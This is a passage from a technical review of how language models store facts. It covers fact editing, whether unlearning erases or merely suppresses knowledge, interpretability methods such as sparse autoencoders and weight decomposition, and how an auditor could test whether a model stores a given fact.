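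### A control signal, an access neuron or an association

Someone trying to change what a model says about a fact could target any of three things, each with a different result.

| Target | What a change alters | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| A control signal, such as the "say a capital" neuron in Llama | The kind of answer the model gives, for many subjects at once | The link between each state and its capital |
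| An access neuron, such as the one for Barack Obama in Qwen2.5-7B | Recall of many facts about one person | The facts themselves, if later layers store them, and any route to them that doesn't use this neuron |
| A stored association, which ROME and MEMIT try to write | One answer about one subject, plus a share of the change for every overlapping key | The reverse statement, most logical consequences and any copies in other layers |

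Changing a control signal affects many subjects and adds no new knowledge to the model, so it is the wrong way to correct a single fact. It is reasonable when the unwanted behaviour is general, such as giving the capital when asked for the state.

Changing an access neuron is more selective, but it affects answers about a person generally rather than a single fact. Yona and colleagues changed such neurons only while the model was running, so removing the intervention restores the original behaviour. Rewriting the neuron's value vector could make the change permanent, but it would probably alter answers about Obama's birthplace and career as well as his spouse. The facts might also remain available through a description such as "the 44th US president", unless that description activates the same neuron.

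Only editing the stored association gives control over a single fact, but interference is also hardest to avoid there. An access neuron might reduce the interference. Suppose one neuron accounts for 99% of the squared length of the key for a name, and that neuron is inactive for another name. The cosine between the two keys is then at most √0.01, or 0.1, so the second name receives no more than 10% of the simple update if its key is equally long. An edit in that layer should do less damage to other names than the same edit in a layer where the key is spread over thousands of neurons. Yona and colleagues found candidate access neurons in the first six layers of Qwen2.5-7B, so one could test this by editing the same facts there and in the middle layers and comparing the damage.

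## Can knowledge be removed, or kept separable by design?

A model that stops giving an answer may have lost the fact, or it may only have stopped using it. The difference matters for private or dangerous information, because later training can bring back a fact that is still in the weights. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal strictly. Take a question whose answer nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the true answer, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning procedure. The procedure has removed the fact if

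I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. If the organization had dated from 1949 and the training text had said so, the weights after unlearning would look the same, apart from random variation in training. Suppression only requires that the model doesn't give the answer.

### Why suppression is easier

Most unlearning methods adjust the weights until the model does badly on a "forget set" while still doing well on a "retain set". Erasing a fact and suppressing it both satisfy this objective, so the outcome depends on which weights training changes most. Suppose n facts each have their own storage weight sᵢ, and all of them pass through one shared control weight g. Their total score is

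g·s₁ + g·s₂ + … + g·sₙ

The gradient for the control weight g is the sum of all the storage weights, while the gradient for each storage weight sᵢ is g. If every weight starts at 1 and there are 1,000 facts, g initially changes 1,000 times as fast as any storage weight. By the time g reaches zero, each storage weight has lost only about 0.05% of its value. If the storage weights also hold facts in the retain set, training on those facts pulls them back towards their old values, which makes erasure even less likely.

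If control is local and content is distributed, we should expect unlearning to suppress facts. Restoring g with some of the forgotten facts should then bring back the rest, which gives us a test for suppression.

### Testing for what is left

Deeb and Roger collected facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of major events in the 20th century. They made Llama 3 8B unlearn all of them, retrained it on 628 questions about these facts, and tested it on the other 157. Since the retraining questions don't help the model answer the test questions, any accuracy above guessing must come from information left in the weights. They defined the recovery rate as the retrained model's test accuracy divided by the original model's test accuracy after the same retraining.

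For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was above 88% for all three methods tested. One method raises the loss on the forget set, one trains the model on wrong answers, and Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) disrupts the model's internal activations on the forget set. The rate somewhat overstates how much information was left, because guessing among four options scores 25%. If the original model scored 65%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 57%. That is about 80% of the way from guessing to the original score, so most of the information would still be there.

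Facts learned later were easier to remove. When Deeb and Roger taught the model the birth years of invented people and then tried to remove them, two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35%, not far above guessing. They had only one such dataset, but the result suggests that tests on newly taught facts can make unlearning look more thorough than it is.

Overlap with useful knowledge doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to erasure. Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on other questions fell to 25%, yet the event years remained recoverable. If overlap were the main obstacle, unlearning should have succeeded once that much damage to the rest of the model was allowed.

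They also checked that their test could detect facts they knew to be hidden. They taught a model birth years by changing only the first half of its layers, then froze that half and trained the second half to hide some of the answers. Accuracy on the hidden birth years fell to 35%, then returned to 83% after they retrained the model on other birth years. However, the test could miss facts that are each hidden by a separate mechanism, so a low recovery rate doesn't prove that the facts were removed.

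### Is the suppression itself local?

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) examines suppression more closely, using Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) to make GPT-2 Medium less toxic. DPO is a form of preference training in which a model learns from pairs of texts to make the preferred text more likely and the other less likely. On 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, while perplexity rose from 21.7 to 23.3.

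Before DPO training, some of the model's MLP neurons had value vectors that promoted insults and swear words. DPO left these vectors almost unchanged, and all of the model's parameters had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals. But the toxic neurons were less active, because the residual stream had shifted slightly and matched their keys less well. The shift came from small changes to many value vectors in earlier layers. Most of the neurons these vectors belonged to were inactive on the prompts, but GELU outputs can be slightly negative, so each neuron still added a small negative multiple of its altered value vector.

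This is nearly the reverse of Balogh's split, since the toxic content is in neurons that people can describe and the control is spread over many others. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, found that control is even more distributed than this account suggests. They changed parts of four pre-DPO models to measure how much of DPO's effect each change reproduced. The table gives their toxicity scores as shares of the full reduction.

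| Change to the original model | GPT-2 Medium | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the 256 most toxic neurons their activations from after DPO | 24% | 3% | 2% | 17% |
| Do the same for four groups of neurons that reduce toxicity | 121% | 85% | 94% | 117% |
| Subtract one "toxicity" direction from the final residual stream | 70% | 63% | 94% | 50% |

The four groups come from the 52% to 58% of all MLP neurons whose changes reduced toxicity, while the other neurons' changes increased it. Yet subtracting a single direction achieved at least half of the effect in every model. The control signal can therefore be described in one word, although no small set of neurons carries it. The g in the calculation above could be a direction like this one, so suppression can be easy without a control neuron.

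However, toxicity is a tendency rather than a fact, and DPO penalizes departures from the original model. Lee, Bai and colleagues suspect this penalty is why the changes were so small and widespread.

In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied how unlearning affects facts about celebrities in Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B. They multiplied each unit's activation by the gradient of the correct answer's probability, which estimates whether the unit supports or inhibits the answer. If unlearning erased a fact, support for the answer should fall. With most of the methods they tested, inhibition grew more than support fell.

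They then added a penalty on new inhibition to one of these methods and retrained Llama on a tenth of the forgotten facts. The model answered 15% of the other forgotten facts correctly, compared with 48% without the penalty. Accuracy on retained facts fell from 89% before unlearning to 85% with the penalty and 81% without it. The 15% is hard to interpret because they stopped unlearning when accuracy reached 33%, which appears to be the level of guessing. But the 48% is well above that level, so the method without the penalty left information behind.

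### The same outputs from different weights

An ideal unlearned model would behave as if it had never seen the material. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether achieving that behaviour is enough to remove the knowledge. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean, and another of the same size on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English model's output probabilities on text in both languages, until the two almost completely agreed.

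Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had lost its Korean. But when both models were trained on Korean, it learned the language much faster than the English-only model. A third model, which started from random weights and learned to copy the same outputs, was about as slow as the English-only model. The same pattern appeared when multiplication and division were removed from a model that could do arithmetic. Two models can therefore behave almost identically while only one retains the knowledge.

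Training a new network to copy another's outputs is called distillation. It can turn suppression into something close to erasure, because the new network learns what the old one does and not what it holds back. It is expensive, so Lee, Foote and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation:

θ_damaged = (1 − α)θ + αβN

Here N is a set of random weights, β sets their scale, and α determines how much of the old network they replace. A larger α removes more of the hidden knowledge, but the repair takes longer. At the strongest setting, the model relearned the knowledge as slowly as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, and the method used 60% to 80% of the compute needed for retraining. Nobody has to locate the knowledge first, because the method damages the whole network.

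Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, looked for the remaining knowledge in the weights. They used two-layer networks like those Adler and colleagues had decoded, which output yes when all the variables in at least one of several groups are true. Each group, called a clause, counts as one piece of knowledge, and the first layer's weights show which neurons detect it. Kodama and colleagues used three methods to remove one clause and confirmed that the network no longer recognized it.

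| Method | Change in the weights that detect the clause (cosine distance) | Epochs to relearn it from examples | Runs in which it returned after training only on other clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising the loss on the clause | 0.000 | 7 | 46% |
| Subtracting the weight changes that strengthen the clause | 0.004 | 10 | 83% |
| Distillation without the clause | 1.013 | 17 | 0% |

A cosine distance of 0 means the weights point in the same direction as before, and 1 means they are perpendicular. The first two methods therefore left the clause almost intact in the weights. For distillation, the slower relearning is better evidence of removal than the large distance, because a network trained from scratch would have its neurons in a different order even if it had learned the clause.

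The last column is more surprising, because the clauses in these runs had no variables in common. Training on the other clauses moved the weights almost straight back towards their values before unlearning. Nobody has explained why, and it may not happen in language models. If it does, routine training could restore suppressed knowledge by accident.

There is also evidence of hidden knowledge in models' activations. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, report that linear classifiers can still read information about forgotten data from these activations. According to *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026), the last stage of a model can become insensitive to information that earlier layers still compute. The outputs can then reveal very little of that information, even if the activations contain a lot of it.

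*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) points out that a model can also infer a removed fact from other facts. A model that has unlearned who Anna's mother is can still work it out if it knows that Ben is her full brother and who his mother is. The proposed method searches for such chains of reasoning and removes the smallest set of links that breaks all of them. Removing one fact completely may therefore mean removing others that nobody wanted to remove, even if every fact has its own neuron.

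### Putting a subject in a chosen place

All of these methods start with a model that has already mixed its knowledge. Developers could instead decide before training where a subject will go. Gradient routing, which Cloud and others introduced in 2024, does this by controlling which weights each training example can change. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved it with a method called selective gradient masking. They reserve some MLP neurons and attention heads in every layer for the subject, such as biology, and treat three kinds of text differently:

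- **Text labelled as biology.** The whole model makes the prediction, but only the reserved weights change.
- **Text labelled as something else.** Training sets the reserved weights to zero while the model makes its prediction, so the other weights learn to work without them.
- **Text without a confident label.** Training proceeds normally and can change any weight.

After training, the reserved weights are permanently set to zero. The original version of gradient routing blocked gradients at the activations of certain layers. Blocking them there disturbed the updates to other weights and still let biology text change some weights outside the reserved part.

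The labels don't have to be complete. Once the reserved neurons are good at predicting biology, an unlabelled biology article will mostly change those neurons too. Shilov and colleagues confirmed this by measuring the gradients in a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They had reserved 64 of 2,048 MLP neurons and one of 32 attention heads per layer for Spanish, about 3% of each. When some Spanish text lacked a label, masking removed Spanish more thoroughly than filtering out the labelled text did, but left the model's English slightly worse.

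They then trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and removed biology. To see how much remained, they measured how much biology text each model needed to return to baseline performance on the subject.

| Method | Biology text needed |
|---|---|
| RMU, applied after ordinary training | 13 million tokens |
| Leaving out biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Leaving out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 92 million tokens |
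| Selective gradient masking | 92 million tokens |

The model trained with masking relearned biology as slowly as a model that had never seen articles on biology or neighbouring subjects. This is good evidence that the knowledge was removed, although the model had only 254 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Among models of 8 to 64 million parameters, the larger ones leaked less of the unlabelled material into their other weights, but nobody knows whether that trend continues at larger sizes.

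The experiment also helps explain why knowledge is distributed. Masking leaves the transformer architecture unchanged and alters only which text updates which weights, so a transformer doesn't have to mix biology with everything else. Ordinary training mixes them because every example can change every weight, and sharing weights is efficient. Keeping biology separate made training on general knowledge 6% slower, required labels, and took up weights that the final model can't use.

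However, masking separates only whole subjects. Two facts about biology can still share the same neurons within the reserved weights, so removing just one would be as hard as in an ordinary model. The reserved weights resemble the modules that Hinton and his co-authors laid out by hand.

### Does explicit routing make content readable?

Some architectures make routing visible by design. In an ordinary transformer, every layer's output has a fixed weight of 1 in the residual stream. Block Attention Residuals, a 2026 design, instead gives each attention or MLP part a weighted mixture of earlier states. The model computes these weights for each input, and they can be read while it runs. *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (Javadov, 2026) tested whether these weights show what the model relies on.

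The task was to find the value paired with a key in a list, with four possible answers. Javadov removed one source at a time from the mixture, rescaled the remaining weights to add up to 1, and measured how much the correct answer's log-probability fell. These are the results for the MLPs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters:

| Source | Average weight | Fall in log-probability when removed |
|---|---|---|
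| Current state | 60% | 1.25 |
| Token embeddings | 23% | 6.38 |
| Most recent completed block of layers | 9% | 0.06 |
| Older blocks | 8% | −0.19 |

The embeddings mattered most, even though the current state had the largest weight. Rescaling doesn't explain this, because removing the current state multiplies the other weights by 2.5, while removing the embeddings multiplies them by only 1.3. Averaging may explain part of it, because the weights are averaged across all layers at the final token, whereas nearly all the effect of the embeddings occurs in the first third of the layers.

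Javadov also loaded an ordinary model into the same architecture, with routing weights set by a fixed formula. These weights were just as visible but contained no information about the input. Javadov concludes that exposing the routing is necessary for interpretation but not sufficient. The experiment supports only the claim that it is not sufficient, since Stolfo and colleagues traced a control signal through GPT-2 without any special architecture. The experiment also covers just one trained model, which answered 54% of the questions correctly, and it concerns which layers the model reads from, not which facts it retrieves.

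Memory layers make the retrieval of content explicit. They store a large table of vectors and read only a few entries for each token. If every fact had its own entry and no copy elsewhere, removing the fact would only require deleting that entry. Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, uses a selection method from a 2019 memory layer by Lample and others to replace the MLP with a very large pool of neurons. A separate gating network selects eight neurons at a time, and the layer's output is

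Σᵢ gᵢ (wᵢ · z) vᵢ

where z is the input, wᵢ and vᵢ are the input and output vectors of a selected neuron, and gᵢ is its gating weight. The gating network doesn't have to score every neuron separately. For a million neurons, it computes two lists of a thousand scores and gives each neuron a different pair. The neurons have no GELU, so the selection is the layer's only nonlinearity. Adding one made predictions worse, raising perplexity from 18.2 to at least 20.6 in a 1.2-billion-parameter model.

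In models of up to 4 billion parameters, the layer performed competitively with ordinary MLPs and mixture-of-experts layers that used the same amount of computation. Sparse selection therefore needn't make predictions worse. However, it requires many more parameters and may run more slowly on current hardware, which is better suited to dense calculations.

The evidence on readability comes from a four-layer model trained on children's stories. Schug found that related words often activated similar combinations of neurons. The combination for "dog" resembled those for other animals, and the combinations for characters' names resembled those for pronouns, but the nearest matches for "wore" had no obvious connection to it. In this model, people can mostly interpret combinations of neurons rather than single neurons.

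Schug also tested simple facts from the stories, such as "The turtle was slow". At the noun, Schug replaced the gating weights with those for another noun and left the neurons unchanged. This shifted the prediction towards the other noun's adjective, so the gating helps select the fact. But the effect was moderate, and it was much larger when Schug replaced the gating weights in all four layers than in any single layer. Even with explicit routing, facts seem to be spread across layers, and some may be in the embeddings.

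Sparser models may still have more readable neurons. Schug cites a finding by Herbst and others that neurons in mixture-of-experts models respond to fewer unrelated things when a smaller share of the experts is active, as Elhage and colleagues had predicted. Schug didn't test whether this makes facts easier to remove. One could delete the neurons that the gating network selects for "turtle", then check whether this removes the fact that turtles are slow and what else it removes.

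## What can an audit read, and what can it not?

Someone auditing a model might want to list everything it knows, or only check whether it knows one particular thing. Balogh's 3,040 opaque neurons suggest that neither is possible by looking inside the model. But he examined those neurons one at a time, and Schug found combinations of neurons easier to interpret than single ones, so it is worth trying other units. Researchers have proposed several units, including features learned by an added network, groups of neurons, parts of a single neuron and parts of the weight matrices.

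### Features from an added network

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes a vector of activations x, such as an MLP's output, and computes

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_pre

Each entry of f is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. f has many more entries than x. Training keeps most entries of f at zero on any given token while bringing x̂ as close to x as possible. Researchers then describe each feature by looking at the text that activates it most.

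The features always miss part of x, and nobody has a description of that part. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which an SAE with 16 million features replaced a single layer's activations in GPT-4, and the model then predicted text only as well as it had after a tenth of its training. In the circuit comparison by Arora and colleagues, the SAE circuits could have a component for the part of x that the features missed, so a circuit could depend on something no one can read.

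The SAEs that Arora and colleagues used for Llama 3.1 8B also have too few features to give each fact its own. They have about 33,000 features per layer, while an MLP layer in that model has about 176 million parameters. Even at 0.05 bits per parameter, the low rate that Allen-Zhu and Li measured on mostly useless text, the layer could store more than 500,000 facts of 15.6 bits each. An SAE could still represent facts through combinations of features, such as "France" and "capital city", but then an auditor couldn't read the model's answer from any single feature.

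A more basic limit is that SAEs describe activations, which exist only while the model processes a text. If the prompt doesn't make the model retrieve a fact, the fact may not show up in any feature. The auditor therefore has to think of a question to ask before an SAE can help interpret the model's response.

Larger SAEs have more specific features. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that a large enough dictionary could give every training example its own feature, because this makes reconstruction easier. A feature that fires only on sentences about one fact may therefore reflect the SAE's size rather than a matching unit in the model.

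The most direct test on facts used GPT-2 Small. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) looked for SAE features that would change which country the model assigns to a city without changing the continent, or the reverse. Four published SAEs did no better than a selection of ordinary neurons. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) cite this in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* as one of several studies in which SAEs did badly in causal tests.

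### Groups of neurons

Shafran and colleagues propose looking for neurons that are active together. They record an MLP's activations in a table A with one row per neuron and one column per token, and approximate it as a product of two smaller tables:

A ≈ ZY

Each column of Z is a group, which assigns a weight to every neuron. Y contains no negative numbers and gives the strength of each group on each token. An algorithm adjusts Z and Y in turn to reduce the squared difference between A and ZY. It keeps only the largest weights in each group, about 154 in GPT-2 Small (5% of the layer's neurons). Multiplying a group by the MLP's output matrix gives the vector that the group adds to the residual stream.

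A language model described each group from the tokens on which the group was strongest, then wrote five sentences that fitted the description and five that didn't. In most layers, more than three quarters of the groups matched the fitting sentences better. A meaningless group would pass about half the time, so the test is fairly easy to pass. The groups were also better than SAE features at steering Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B towards a concept, though Shafran and colleagues scored each feature by its best result over a range of steering strengths.

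The most informative example is the days of the week. In GPT-2 Small, the method found a group for each day, and the seven groups shared a core of neurons. Shafran and colleagues tested this structure in GPT-2 Large by amplifying different sets of neurons after the prompt "I think that":

| Neurons amplified | Change in the logit of their own day | Change in the logits of the other days |
|---|---|---|
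| Core shared by all seven days | – | +4.7 to +6.0 for every day |
| Thursday only | +4.5 | −1.7 to +0.6 |
| Sunday only | +2.6 | −2.0 to −0.4 |
| Tuesday only | +0.5 | −3.3 to −2.2 |

So a concept can be distributed over many neurons, share most of them with related concepts, and still be readable. A neuron in the shared core would look ambiguous to anyone who inspected it alone. But the experiment doesn't test facts about the concept "Thursday", such as which day comes next.

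Shafran and colleagues don't report what share of the activations their groups reconstruct. They used 200 sentences about 20 main concepts, and at most 400 groups in the main experiments. The method can find only what those sentences activate, so an auditor looking for a particular fact would have to include text about it.

### Parts of a single neuron

A neuron that responds to several unrelated things may be easier to describe after splitting its weights. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, use a method called ROTATE to do this without running the model on any text. ROTATE multiplies a neuron's weight vector w by the unembedding matrix U to get one score per token in the vocabulary. If most scores are near zero and a few are very large, the scores have high kurtosis, and the large ones often belong to related words.

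This idea draws on earlier work by Hong and others, who found single neurons in Llama 2 7B and OLMo-7B that, when ablated, made the model worse at producing knowledge about a particular concept. The typical neuron of this kind had a higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama and 95% in OLMo.

Starting from w, ROTATE searches for a rotated vector v with a higher kurtosis by minimizing

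−λ log(1 + kurtosis(vU)) + 1 − cos(w, v)

The first term favours directions that pick out a few words, and the rest penalizes directions that point away from the original neuron. ROTATE then hides the words it has found and searches again, 50 times per weight vector. Avrahamy and colleagues call the resulting directions vocabulary channels.

Together, the channels reproduce the original weights, w, with a cosine above 0.95. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the method keeps every channel close to w. The sum of 50 vectors that each have a cosine of 0.4 with w, but are otherwise unrelated, would already have a cosine of 0.95 with w.

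Avrahamy and colleagues also tested whether the channels predict behaviour, using 100 random neurons from each of two layers in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B:

| Test | ROTATE | SAE features | Chance or random descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text that fits a channel's description activates the neuron more than other text | 46–71% | 33–49% | 17–25% |
| A language model picks the right channel description out of five for a text that activates the neuron | 49–60% | 36–49% | 20% |

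The second test covers only the 1,000 strongest activations among 2 million tokens. The descriptions account for about half of a neuron's strongest responses, but the test does not measure how well they explain the weaker ones, which are far more common.

They also removed channels one at a time. Removing the channel that best matched an input drove the neuron's activation towards zero, while removing a different channel left it nearly unchanged. Part of this difference is expected, because the best-matching channel tends to contribute most to the activation.

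To interpret output weights, the researchers had the model itself put a neuron's output vector into words. They gave it a short series of repetitions, such as "cat → cat", and inserted the vector where the next word would go. Removing a channel made its words 87% to 90% less frequent in the response, while removing a different channel made them slightly more frequent.

Having a model describe its own vectors in words is attractive for an audit because the auditor doesn't have to guess in advance what they contain. But the method can easily miss information. Hochman and colleagues used a similar method and usually failed to recover a person's name.

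### Pieces of the weight matrices

Bushnaq and colleagues, half of whom work at the interpretability company Goodfire, divide up the weights of a whole model. They approximate each weight matrix by a sum of simple matrices:

W ≈ Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ

Each piece responds to one input direction, V_c, and writes in one output direction, U_c. The associative memory described earlier has the same form, and each of its pieces was a fact. Here nobody knows in advance what the pieces are, and there can be more of them than the matrix has rows or columns.

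A second network estimates how necessary each piece is at each token, as a number g between 0 and 1. The method then sets the piece's strength anywhere between g and 1, so an unnecessary piece can be off, fully on or partly on. Training rewards decompositions in which few pieces are necessary and the output stays the same whatever strengths the others are given. The method tests this with random strengths and also searches for the combination that changes the output most.

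They applied this to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters and got about 10,000 active pieces, of which an average of 205 were necessary at any one token. The table shows how well the model predicted text with different settings. The last column gives the point in training at which the original model performed equally well.

| Pieces in use | Perplexity | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
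| Original weights | 15.0 | 100% |
| All pieces at full strength | 15.2 | 82% |
| Unnecessary pieces at random strengths | 17.1 | 27% |
| Necessary pieces only | 18.9 | 12% |

The pieces add up to almost the whole model, but using only the necessary ones gives noticeably worse predictions. The decomposition also fails under a deliberate search for damaging combinations. After 160 steps, the output had little in common with the original model's.

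Many of the pieces have a clear function, including some that are spread across several attention heads. One of these, a control signal in layer 1, is necessary on 97% of tokens and makes several heads attend to recent tokens. When the researchers removed pieces of the same kind one by one, only the removal of this one greatly reduced attention to recent tokens.

The example closest to a fact is the sentence "The princess lost her crown". After "lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 58.6%. Pieces in the first MLP detect that "princess" is female, and attention in the last layer carries this information to "lost". Removing one of the attention pieces makes "his" the top prediction. One of the MLP pieces on this path also responds to female names, text about women in general, and scientific text, so the link between "princess" and "female" seems to have no piece of its own.

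The same example shows how a readable explanation can mislead. Bushnaq and colleagues found six pieces that produce "her" with 89.5% probability when all the others are off. When the researchers switched some of the others back on in the most damaging combination, the probability fell below 0.05%. A set of 150 pieces kept it at 44.3% under the same kind of test. In the real model, the six work alongside pieces that promote other words and pieces that hold those back, so an auditor who took the six to be the whole mechanism would be mistaken.

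### Did any of these methods find a fact?

These experiments find concepts, word associations and grammatical functions, but none shows that a method can recover individual facts like those in Balogh's prompts, such as the capital of France. The Dallas circuit that Arora and colleagues traced comes closer, but they started from a question whose answer they already knew. They also acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

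Which facts Balogh's 3,040 unnamed neurons hold remains an open question, although tools for studying them exist. Shafran and colleagues applied their method to several layers of GPT-2 Small and compared it with SAEs that OpenAI had trained on the model's MLP outputs. An earlier version of Bushnaq and colleagues' method has been tried on one layer of the same model. None of these works investigates which facts Balogh's neurons hold.

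Decomposing those neurons might well make them more readable. It would probably not reveal a database of capitals, because Balogh's test suggests that "Paris" does not come from that layer. The middle layers are a better place to look for facts. Researchers could usefully test one of these layers by decomposing it without using any questions about a chosen set of facts, then predicting the model's answers to those questions from the decomposition alone. If they could predict answers they didn't already know, the layer's knowledge would be readable in the sense an auditor needs.

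### What a recognition signal reveals

Even if auditors can't list what a model knows, they might still be able to detect whether it knows something. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used SAEs to find directions in the model's activations that indicate whether it recognizes an entity, such as an athlete or a film, as one it can recall facts about.

Ferrando and colleagues found these directions with SAEs trained on a base model, which had learned only to predict text. Changing them in the chat version changed whether it refused to answer. They infer that chat training used a recognition mechanism that already existed. The directions also disrupt attention heads that normally carry an entity's attributes to the end of the prompt, so they seem to affect retrieval as well as the decision to answer.

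Lindsey and others at Anthropic described a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Features for declining to answer are active by default. When the model recognizes a name, "known" features suppress them, and the model answers. It correctly said that Michael Jordan plays basketball, and declined to name a sport for Michael Batkin, an invented person. When the researchers activated the "known" features for Batkin, the model claimed that he played chess.

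The mechanism can also fail without any intervention. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper he did not write. The researchers think it recognized his name, which suppressed the default refusal, even though it couldn't recall any of his papers. They based this explanation on a simplified replacement for the model, and the method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

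Recognizing a name and storing a particular fact about it are therefore separate, and their combinations lead to different behaviour:

| | The model stores the fact | The model doesn't store the fact |
|---|---|---|
| It recognizes the name | It usually answers from memory | It may invent an answer |
| It doesn't recognize the name | It may decline, although the fact is in its weights | It usually declines |

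A recognition signal is most useful for finding answers that should be checked again. If the signal is on but the model's answers change with the wording of the question, the model may be making them up. If the signal is off and the model declines to answer, the auditor knows why it declined but still can't tell whether the model stores the fact. The signal also doesn't show whether an answer is true. A model trained on many repetitions of a false birthplace could recognize the person, reliably retrieve that birthplace and state it confidently.

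### What follows from a result

An auditor can compare the possible explanations of a result with a standard formula from probability:

new odds that the fact is stored = old odds × P(result if stored) / P(result if not stored)

The fraction measures the strength of the evidence. The values in this table are invented, but they show how much the strength can vary.

| Result | Probability if stored | Probability if not stored | Odds multiply by |
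|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer to a question with two options | 95% | 50% | 1.9 |
| Right answer that a guess would give 1 time in 1,000 | 80% | 0.1% | 800 |
| The recognition signal is on | 90% | 30% | 3 |
| No single neuron seems to hold the fact | 95% | 99% | 0.96 |
| Several tests that together detect 80% of known facts find nothing | 20% | 99% | 0.2 |

A positive result can establish that a model stores a fact, provided that an informed guess is an unlikely explanation. For example, "French" is a good guess for the native language of anyone born in France, so a correct answer is weak evidence that the model knows the person. A probe, which is a classifier trained to read a property from the model's activations, has the same problem. With enough training examples, it may also learn the answers itself, so an auditor should test it on facts that its training didn't include.

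Failing to find a fact in any single neuron is only weak evidence that the model doesn't store it, because most stored facts can't be found in a single neuron either. A negative result is informative only if the auditor knows how often the method finds facts that the model definitely stores. Repeating weak tests can add little evidence, because they may all fail for the same reason. If one mechanism suppresses a fact in every answer, asking twenty questions is little better than asking one.

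A signal can predict what a model will do without controlling that behaviour, as N2123 does in GPT-2. This matters if someone wants to use the signal as a safeguard. Even when an intervention on a signal changes behaviour, as in Ferrando and colleagues' work on refusals, it shows only that the signal can influence behaviour at the strength tested.

Claims about location need still more evidence. If a few units can produce an answer by themselves, the rest of the model may contain another copy. Arora and colleagues therefore also measure what they call completeness. They hold the circuit C at its average activations and calculate

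(m(rest of the model) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is the same difference between two logits as in their faithfulness score, M is the full model and ∅ is the model with every unit held at its average. A value near 0 means that the rest of the model can't produce the behaviour without the circuit. This rules out a second route that is working at the time, but not one that appears after further training.

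### An imagined audit

Suppose an auditor has the weights of a chat model and wants to know whether it stores the birthplace of Anna Hughes, a little-known chemist. The training data may have included a web page saying she was born in Swansea. Before testing, the auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that the model stores this fact. The example and its numbers are invented.

Her surname is common in Wales, so "Swansea" is a reasonable guess. To measure how reasonable, the auditor makes up 200 other chemists with Welsh surnames and runs every test on them too.

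**Questions.** The model answers that it has no information about Anna Hughes. The auditor then looks at the model's probabilities. After "The chemist Anna Hughes was born in", the model gives "Swansea" a probability of 4%. For the invented chemists, the average is 3% and the highest is 9%. So far there is no sign that the model has any information about her.

**Recognition.** The signal for an unknown name is on, which explains why the model declined. But it would also be on if the model had seen her name only a few times and still retained her birthplace, so the auditor can't use it to tell whether the model knows where she was born.

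The auditor trains a probe, a classifier that predicts a person's birthplace from the model's vector at their name, on 1,000 people whose birthplaces the model knows. It predicts the right town for 60% of other such people. It predicts Swansea for Anna Hughes, but also for 10 of the 200 invented chemists, or 5%. If the probe worked equally well for little-known people, this result would multiply the odds by twelve, raising the probability from 10% to 57%. It probably works less well for them, so the true figure should be lower.

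The auditor intervenes by suppressing the "unknown" signal at her name, then asks again. The model now answers "Swansea", with a probability of 35%. The answer alone is weak evidence, because the same intervention makes the model name a town for nearly every invented chemist. But the model never gives "Swansea" more than 12% for any of them. Suppose that a rise this large would occur for half of the people whose birthplace is stored, and for 1 in 100 of those whose birthplace is not. The odds then rise fiftyfold, and the original 10% probability becomes 85%.

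The auditor shouldn't multiply this by the probe result, because both tests depend on the same vector and could be wrong for the same reason. A better next step would be to ask about something else on the same web page, such as where she studied, and repeat the comparison with the invented chemists.

To look for the location, the auditor holds the 40 most influential neurons at their averages, and the probability of "Swansea" falls back to 4%. The answer therefore depended on those neurons in this test. They may store her birthplace, or they may help to process her name, in which case holding them at their averages should also make other facts about her harder to retrieve. Deleting them would not guarantee that the birthplace was gone. To check whether it was, the auditor would need a test such as retraining the model on other people's birthplaces and seeing whether hers returns.

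If every test had come out negative, the auditor would need to know how often these tests miss a stored fact. The auditor could estimate this by teaching a copy of the model 100 invented birthplaces, training it to decline questions about them, and running the same tests. If the tests detected 80 of the 100, a negative result for Anna Hughes would reduce the 10% to about 2%. That figure would still be uncertain, because Deeb and Roger's experiments suggest that models can store recently taught facts differently from those learned in pretraining.

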